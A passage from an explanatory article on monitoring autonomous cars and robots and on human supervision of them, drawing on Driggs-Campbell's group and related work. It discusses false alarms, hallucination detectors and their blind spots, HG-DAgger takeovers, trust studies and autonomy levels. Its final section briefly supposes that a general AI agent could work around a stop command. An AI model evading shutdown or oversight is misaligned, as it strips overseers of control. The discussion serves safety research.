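The dataset marks the start of each anomaly as the moment when it becomes inevitable, often before the crash. An alarm at that moment could help a car avoid a crash between other vehicles. If the car itself is about to crash, though, the alarm may only let it reduce the damage.

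### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor checks a robot once a second, and one check in 1,000 comes just before a failure. The monitor catches 95 percent of those and raises a false alarm on 2 percent of the others. In 100,000 checks, 100 come just before a failure, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also raises about 1,998 false alarms in the other 99,900, so only about 4.5 percent of its alarms (95 of 2,093) are real.

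A person watching this robot would get about 75 alarms an hour, with 21 false alarms for every real one. If each check took 30 seconds, they would spend over half their time on one robot. They would soon learn to assume that the next alarm was false. The monitor's 95 percent catch rate would then be of little use, because detecting a failure helps only if someone responds.

Catching more failures barely raises the share of alarms that are real, which would stay below 5 percent even if the monitor caught every failure. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent would raise that share to nearly half.

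The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often the robot fails. In PAAD's two-day test set, about one moment in ten came before a failure, and at that rate 84 percent of the hypothetical monitor's alarms would be real. As engineers make a robot more reliable, that share falls, even if the monitor works as well as before.

PAAD reduces false alarms by waiting for three high scores in a row. Errors in consecutive scores aren't independent, because a leaf that covers the camera now will probably still cover it a tenth of a second later. The false alarm rate therefore falls less than it would with independent errors, which would reduce a 2 percent rate to eight in a million.

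The robot can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. Slowing down for a second is a minor disruption, so the robot can do it often and call a person only when an alarm persists. Limiting those calls matters even more when one person supervises many robots. In their 2020 paper, Ji and colleagues warned that an oversensitive monitor would interrupt a robot so often that it couldn't work, while an insensitive one would let the robot come to harm.

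### When unusual events are harmless and familiar ones are dangerous

Using anomalies as a stand-in for failures causes both false alarms and missed failures, and Xen made both kinds of error. Its scene expert gave high anomaly scores when the car changed lanes sharply or drove fast through a complex urban area, because the picture changed too quickly to predict. Ji and colleagues say that these scores look the same as those from real anomalies. They suggest giving the scene expert data on the car's own movement so that it can account for the changing picture.

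Xen also performed poorly on accidents that begin gradually, such as two vehicles slowly drifting toward each other. Better sensors might help the monitor measure that movement, but the movement doesn't look unusual until late.

Other dangers depend on what an object means. Summify's automated summary of another researcher's 2026 Stanford seminar, also called "Towards Trustworthy Autonomy", gives the example of a car that stops for a stop sign printed on a T-shirt. The sign looks normal and the car's software recognises it confidently, so a monitor that checks for strange images or low confidence would not flag it.

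PAAD avoids some of this because it learned from cases in which a person had to help, whether or not those cases looked unusual. But it can only learn about failures that have happened often enough to be in its data. A monitor for rare failures has to generalise from something else, and unusualness is a reasonable place to start as long as nobody treats the absence of an alarm as proof of safety.

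### Hallucination in models that make decisions

Researchers hope that foundation models, the large, broadly trained AI models behind chatbots and other systems, can supply the common sense that older robot software lacks. But these models also produce confident-sounding nonsense, known as hallucinations. Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell argue in their review *Hallucination Detection in Foundation Models for Decision-Making* (2024, published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2025) that systems using these models need a way to detect hallucinations before they are used where safety is at stake. The review is the group's closest link to current work on AI safety.

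They define a hallucination as an output that could seem plausible but breaks the system's constraints, departs from what its designers want in real use, or has nothing to do with the task. An engineer can turn this into tests. If someone asks a kitchen robot to make pasta, a step that the robot physically can't perform breaks a hard constraint. A plan with 20 steps where eight would do is undesirable, and a suggestion of music to play while cooking is irrelevant. A bad plan is more likely to fool someone if it reads plausibly.

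In their driving example, a model sends a car to a petrol station that has closed, plans a route against the flow of traffic, and then reports pedestrians who aren't there, which makes the car respond wrongly.

*Leveraging NTPs for Efficient Hallucination Detection in VLMs* (2025) notes that hallucination has no universal definition across fields. Chakraborty and colleagues' definition is practical, but broad enough to cover almost any bad decision that looks reasonable. The more recent *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* defines hallucination more narrowly as an inaccurate internal model of the world that shows in the output.

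Suppose a model correctly describes a busy crossing and then recommends speeding through it. This is a hallucination under the first definition but not the second, because the description is accurate. A monitoring program that only checks the model's factual claims would not flag the recommendation.

### How the detection methods work

Chakraborty and colleagues sort detection methods by how much access to the model they need. White-box methods need access to its internal workings. In one, a small classifier uses the activity in one layer of the network to estimate whether a statement is true. This can't be done with most commercial models, because their owners don't give that access.

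Grey-box methods need the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs. The review describes KnowNo, in which a language model proposes several next actions for a robot. Its designers first run it on example tasks with known answers and set a probability cut-off that the right action meets as often as the user requires, say 90 percent of the time. On a new task, the robot drops every action below the cut-off. If more than one remains, it asks a person for help. For example, if it is told to heat a bowl when a metal one and a plastic one are on the table, it might keep both options and ask.

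This technique, conformal prediction, gives a statistical guarantee, but only if the new tasks resemble the examples. It also assumes that people will answer helpfully, so too many questions would cause the same trouble as too many alarms. A 2024 paper from Driggs-Campbell's group, listed on the HCA Lab's publications page, applies conformal prediction to robots moving through crowds.

Black-box methods need only the model's output. A common one is to ask the model the same question several times and look for contradictions. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. But a model that makes the same mistake every time will pass, and each extra answer takes time that a moving robot may not have. To check plans, an engineer can instead write the constraints in formal logic and have a program test each plan against them. This check is rigorous, but it covers only the constraints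 that someone wrote down.

Most of this research concerns chatbots' answers rather than robots' actions. Only eight of the 40 methods in the review had been applied to planning, and none of those examines the model's internal workings. The review also concedes that listing every failure in advance is nearly impossible. It advises engineers to start with hard constraints and users' preferences, then probe the model for more failures. Where safety is critical, it recommends using both detection and prevention.

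### Newer work on monitoring language models

*PARALLAX* (2026), which evaluated 22 detection methods on 12 language models, gives reasons to distrust some of the high scores in this field. It included, as a control, a detector that used only the wording of the text. If that detector does well on a test, the false examples are worded differently from the true ones, and a method that scores about the same using the model's internal activity may only be detecting the wording. Competing methods to PAAD had a similar flaw when they used the camera picture and ignored the planned path. A robot monitor needs controls like this too, such as changing the plan while keeping the picture the same.

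*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) derives limits on how quickly a monitor can catch a hallucination, which it treats as a change that begins at some point in the output. It builds on CUSUM, a classic method that adds up small signs of change and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches the change sooner but causes more false alarms. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, also includes a probability threshold in its definition of hallucination. A sensible choice of either threshold depends on how serious a missed failure and a false alarm would each be.

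The Stanford seminar described a monitor that combines a small, fast model with a slower large language model. The fast model compares the current scene with stored past experience about 20 times a second. If the scene looks unfamiliar, the language model assesses whether it's dangerous and what to do, while the robot's controller keeps a safe fallback available. According to Summify, the fast models were very accurate at detecting that something was different, but the language models still gave false alarms and weren't yet fully reliable.

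Ji and colleagues had proposed something similar as future work for Xen, with a large vision-language model as a fourth expert that would run less often than the other three. In both designs, the slow model can explain why a strange scene is harmless, which should reduce false alarms. The Stanford design is more likely to miss dangers that look familiar, because its language model only examines scenes that the fast model has already flagged. Xen's fourth expert would check the road at regular intervals whether or not anything had been flagged, so it might catch them.

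## Studies of people who supervise, correct and ride in autonomous systems

A monitor's last step is often to call a person, and safety then depends on what that person does. Since her doctoral years at Berkeley, Driggs-Campbell has studied how people and partly automated cars share control. At Stanford, she also began studying how a car can learn from a human driver's corrections.

### Learning from takeovers

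The simplest way to teach a car by example is behavioural cloning, which means recording a good driver and training a neural network to copy what they do. Good drivers rarely go near the edge of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back from it. A small steering error takes the car into situations unfamiliar to the network, which then makes larger errors.

An older algorithm, DAgger, deals with this by letting the learner do some of the driving during training. At each step, DAgger randomly picks, with weighted odds, whether the expert or the learner controls the car, and it records the expert's choice either way. This is harder for a human expert than for a program, because the wheel responds to the person only some of the time. That can feel like a delay in the steering, and people who feel a delay tend to overcorrect, which makes the recorded corrections worse.

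*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), with Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer as senior authors, is "human-gated" (HG) because a human expert decides who drives. The learner drives until the expert thinks it is in danger. The expert then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. Only the expert's actions during these recoveries become new training data, so the expert always has full control while teaching.

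### Measuring a network's doubt

The learner in HG-DAgger is an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained to do the same job. Each network proposes a steering angle and a speed. The networks mostly agree in situations like those in the training data, but their proposals vary more in unfamiliar situations because the data did little to constrain them there.

The program turns this spread into a single number, which the researchers call doubt. It squares the variance of the proposed steering angles and the variance of the proposed speeds, adds the squares, and takes the square root of the sum. Low doubt doesn't guarantee a good decision, since all the networks may have learned the same mistake from the same data.

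The program records the doubt at each takeover and sets the threshold for too much doubt at the average of the last quarter of these records. After 40 takeovers, for example, the threshold is the average of the last ten. It uses only the late takeovers because by then the learner closely resembles the finished version.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary vehicles. Each method started from 10,000 recorded expert actions and added up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two methods. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, as the learner got more control. They suspect that the apparent steering delay had worsened the expert's corrections.

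The threshold also separated safer situations from riskier ones. The trained car crashed about 7.5 times per kilometre when it started in a situation with doubt above the threshold, compared with 0.6 times when it started below. It also left the road 20 times as often when it started above the threshold.

The team then tested the policies in a real car with simulated obstacles. The behavioural-cloning policy hit one obstacle and left the road six times. DAgger's policy hit one obstacle and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. The crash rates imply that the first two policies drove only about a kilometre each, and Kelly and colleagues say they had too little real-car data to draw firm conclusions.

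The threshold depends on how quickly the person reacts. If a driver reacts late, the car will probably have gone further into unfamiliar territory, so the recorded doubt will be higher and the threshold too lenient. Kelly and colleagues found that raising the threshold by a fairly small factor made dangerous parts of the road count as safe. They warn in a footnote that the method is unsuitable where the expert can't quickly recognise and react to danger.

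### Letting a rule decide who is in control

A few months earlier, *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) had used a rule to decide whether the expert or the learner acts. Both propose an action at every step, and the learner may act only if its proposal is close to the expert's and its uncertainty is low.

In an experiment with a simulated pendulum, the learner sometimes matched the expert by chance in unfamiliar situations, including dangerous ones, and a rule based on closeness alone let it act there. A rule based on doubt kept it near situations it had seen before. On a simulated running robot, the doubt rule produced a better learner than the closeness rule for the same loss of performance during training. Using both rules together was more cautious than using either alone.

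No people took part in these tests; the expert was a control formula for the pendulum and a trained program for the running robot. *CubeDAgger* (2025), which still uses EnsembleDAgger as its baseline, notes that an automatic rule avoids the delay of waiting for a human decision. But a human expert would have to steer constantly, even when the car was not using their input, which Kelly and colleagues wanted to avoid.

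Menda and colleagues also admit that their method treats familiar situations as safe, a weakness it shares with anomaly detection. For example, measured doubt will be low for a robot that passes through a narrow gate a hundred times a day, even though a small error will still make it hit the gatepost.

### Reported trust and deserved trust

On the Human-Centered Autonomy Lab page about her research, Driggs-Campbell says that designing with the user in mind can "increase overall trust in the automation". But Julie Shah, a roboticist at MIT, says in MIT News' *Researchers creating improved interfaces to help machines and humans work together* (2016) that more trust isn't the right goal, because these systems will always be imperfect. She wants people to calibrate their trust, so that they rely on a system only as far as it deserves.

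Shah's standard is better for safety but harder to test. Researchers can measure reported trust with a questionnaire. To find out whether that trust is deserved, they also need to know how well the system works.

Rezvani, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Trustworthy Automation*, studied displays that convey a car's "internal and external awareness", roughly its own state and what it has noticed around it. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *To Explain or Not to Explain*, cite this work and a 2017 follow-up as evidence that the amount and type of information affect people's trust and awareness of the situation. A display that can raise trust could also raise it in a car that drives badly.

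Shen and colleagues showed 38 short driving clips to 18 people, mostly students, who imagined that they were passengers in a self-driving car. After each clip, the participants rated how much they needed an explanation, from 1 to 10. Average ratings for the clips ranged from 2.3 to 8.2. People often disagreed about the same clip, though less about near-crashes than about ordinary driving. Cautious drivers wanted explanations more than aggressive ones did.

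The researchers gauged trust by asking participants which seat they would choose in an ordinary car, a self-driving car, and a self-driving car that explains itself. They judged that 83 percent of those who changed seats once the self-driving car explained itself had become more relaxed. The study had 18 participants, so that could be as few as five people out of six. Moving to the back is also ambiguous, because a passenger might sit there to relax or because it's safer in a crash. None of the clips included an explanation, so participants had to imagine a car that gave one.

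Fourteen of the 18 said they had little trust in self-driving cars, but 13 rated the reliability of such a car's explanations above five out of ten, so at least nine did both. People like these could come to trust a car too much if its explanations make its driving sound better than it is.

The explanations people prefer can also differ from those that make them drive safely. Shen and colleagues describe an earlier simulator study by Koo and others, in which a partly automated car told drivers what it was doing, why, or both. Drivers preferred to hear only why. They drove most safely when they heard both, but hearing both also made them feel worse.

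### Previewing a new autopilot

*AutoPreview* (Shen, Wijayaratne and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing whether people understood a system. It proposed letting drivers try out a new autopilot while still driving the car themselves. A copy of the autopilot would run in the background and show what it would do, such as change lanes, without controlling the car.

Ten people took part in the pilot study, in two groups of five. One group watched a three-minute video of a simulated car under the autopilot's control. The other group watched a car that the autopilot wasn't controlling, with arrows showing when the autopilot would have changed lanes. Everyone then predicted when the autopilot would change lanes in eight new scenes.

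| Measure | Watched the autopilot drive | Watched the preview |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted timing | 1.51 seconds | 1.00 second |
| Average confidence (0 to 1) | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Would use the autopilot | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The people who saw the preview made better predictions but were less confident. Shen and colleagues treat the low confidence and the reluctance to use the autopilot as limitations of their display. But they had deliberately made this autopilot change lanes aggressively, so declining to use it may have been good judgment. The difference in willingness to use it could also be chance. If two of the ten participants would have agreed to use it with or without the preview, both would end up in the group without it 22 percent of the time.

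The preview in the study was also more accurate than a real one might be. The researchers wrote the rules for both the autopilot and its copy, so the two matched. A car company would have to train the copy to imitate the autopilot, and any errors in the copy would give drivers a false picture of the autopilot.

### When drivers stop taking advice

In *Lessons in Cooperation* (2024), Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues studied a system that advises a human driver. Sixteen volunteers with an average age of about 24 drove a simulated car around a ring road with 39 other cars. Nine versions of the system suggested speeds meant to smooth stop-and-go traffic. Each version kept its advice fixed for 5, 7 or 10 seconds at a time.

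Drivers preferred the slower changes. The 10-second versions scored 70 out of 100 for usability, compared with 47 for the 5-second versions. But drivers rated their likelihood of using the 10-second versions on a motorway at an average of 2.8 out of 5. Nine of the 16 said the speedometer display could be distracting.

Eight drivers said they would ignore some or all of the advice because they had lost trust in it. One used very high suggestions only as a hint to speed up a little. Another thought they could follow the advice for two minutes in real traffic before giving up on it. Drivers also expected each version to behave like the earlier ones, although the versions differed.

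Trust depended heavily on whether the advice matched how the person would have driven without it. Hasan and colleagues recommend adapting the advice to each driver's style, which would probably make people more willing to follow it. This could also make the advice less useful, since the system is meant to change how people drive. The study didn't compare drivers' trust in each version with how well that version reduced congestion, so it can't show whether drivers trusted the more effective versions more.

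### How often a field robot needs help

In 2020, Driggs-Campbell, Girish Chowdhary and Chinmay Soman proposed a scale of autonomy for farm robots based on how much human attention a robot needs. No-Till Farmer's *Know What You Want When It Comes to Autonomy* reports that they developed it to help engineers and buyers judge real robots. The levels below come from *Increasing the Level of Autonomy for Agricultural Robots Through Effective Interaction*, by Driggs-Campbell, Chowdhary and colleagues. The times are the intervals between human interventions, according to the online summary *Levels of Autonomy for Robots*.

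| Level | What the person does | Time between interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Controls the robot throughout | Not applicable |
| 1 | Keeps the robot in sight ("hands off") | 5 minutes |
| 2 | Stays on site or nearby ("eyes off") | 1 hour |
| 3 | Oversees many robots ("mind off") | 8 hours |
| 4 | Supervises from off site ("monitoring off") | 3 days |
| 5 | Leaves the robot to adapt and improve ("development off") | Not applicable |

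This is a practical way to describe autonomy, because a farmer can use it to work out how many people the robots will need. Ten robots at level 1 would together need help every 30 seconds on average, compared with every 48 minutes at level 3.

The time between interventions is a poor measure of safety. A robot that stalls harmlessly once an hour gets a lower autonomy level than one that runs into a worker once a week. An inattentive supervisor can also make a robot look more autonomous, because unnoticed failures don't lead to interventions.

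Other groups have used levels to adjust or limit a robot's freedom. In *MOSAIC* (2026), a framework for robot teams, a robot drops to a lower level of autonomy when it needs human help. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, sets limits according to the task. Under *ARC*, a robot that physically assists people would need live supervision, and no robot could get approval to work without any supervision or limits.

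### One supervisor and many robots

At level 3, a supervisor has to decide which robot to help first. *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell, 2022) studies this decision for robots that get stuck between crop rows. The supervisor has to walk to each robot, so helping one changes how long it takes to reach the others.

Their program values each stuck robot by how much further it could travel with help than without. It then looks for the route with the highest total value after subtracting a penalty for the supervisor's time. Suppose robot A could travel another 100 metres if someone freed it, robot B could travel another 30, and the penalty is 5 metres per minute. If A adds 4 minutes to the route, helping it is worth 80 metres (100 − 20). If B adds 10 minutes, helping it would lose 20 metres (30 − 50), so B has to wait. The program repeats the calculation at every step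 because the robots keep moving and failing.

Ji and colleagues tested the program on simulated farms with four, six or nine robots, comparing it with rival methods such as always going to the nearest stuck robot. In each setting, it finished the work about 2 to 5 percent sooner than the best rival method. Stuck robots waited longer for help than under some rival methods, because the program sometimes left one waiting to save time later.

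The supervisor was also simulated. It always knew which robots had failed, followed the plan exactly and never got tired. In the tests with six robots, it was away from its base 96 to 99 percent of the time, which would exhaust a real person. Ji and colleagues cite studies in which requests from a team of robots overwhelmed a single operator. A good route wouldn't solve that problem if the robots fail too often.

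### Inattention and slow takeovers

The main objection to relying on supervisors is that people are bad at watching machines that nearly always work. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported experiments in which people watched a pointer for two hours to spot occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. A driver who has handed control to an autopilot has the same dull job, and may also have lost track of the traffic by the time the car needs help.

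In tests of partly automated cars, drivers took 2.3 seconds on average to respond to an urgent alert. They took 17 seconds when the alert began gently and became more urgent, perhaps partly because it included a countdown. At a motorway speed of 30 metres per second, a car travels about 70 metres in 2.3 seconds and 510 metres in 17. The cars in HG-DAgger's simulated risk tests started at 4 to 5 metres per second, which gives a supervisor much more time to respond.

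Work by Driggs-Campbell's group addresses part of this objection. HG-DAgger needs the expert mainly during training, when their only job is to watch the car and the learner still makes enough mistakes to keep them alert. For the finished car, Kelly and colleagues suggested handing control to a more cautious program when the learner's uncertainty gets too high. This wouldn't depend on human reactions, but they left it for future work. The group's monitors can also watch for failures in place of a person, if false alarms are rare enough.

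The group's studies of people don't test long periods of supervision. AutoPreview's video lasted three minutes, the trials of speed advice lasted five, and the survey on explanations took 40 minutes with breaks. The HCA Lab's publication list includes a 2022 paper on audio messages for supervising farm robots and a 2024 preprint on how distracted drivers want cars to communicate, so the group is aware of the problem. A stronger test would measure how long people take to notice a rare failure after supervising a reliable robot for several hours.

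### Human control of AI agents

Companies that build general AI agents also want people to be able to step in. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task ("Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control", THE Journal, September 2026). Under the draft, models must accept being shut down and fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

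HG-DAgger similarly lets the person override the system. The expert took control of the test car by turning the steering wheel, and the learner could not prevent it. A general agent that can write code and use other computers might find a way around a stop command, so its developers also have to train it to accept one.

A person also has to know when to step in. Most drivers can see that a car is heading for a parked van, even if they can't explain what its neural network did wrong. Someone supervising a more capable AI agent may have to judge software or scientific work that they couldn't have produced themselves, so they might not know when to press the stop button, even if it works.

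HG-DAgger would give no warning in this situation. An expert who doesn't recognise an error doesn't take over, so the learner gets no correction and the program doesn't record a doubt value for that moment. Kelly and colleagues' footnote about experts who can't quickly recognise danger also applies here, although it was about physical systems.

Some drivers in Hasan and colleagues' study had a milder version of this problem. Smoothing a traffic jam can require driving slowly with open road ahead, and drivers who got such advice complained that it was causing the jam. They could see the gap in front of them but not the traffic on the rest of the ring. Some of the advice may have been bad, but the drivers couldn't reliably tell which.
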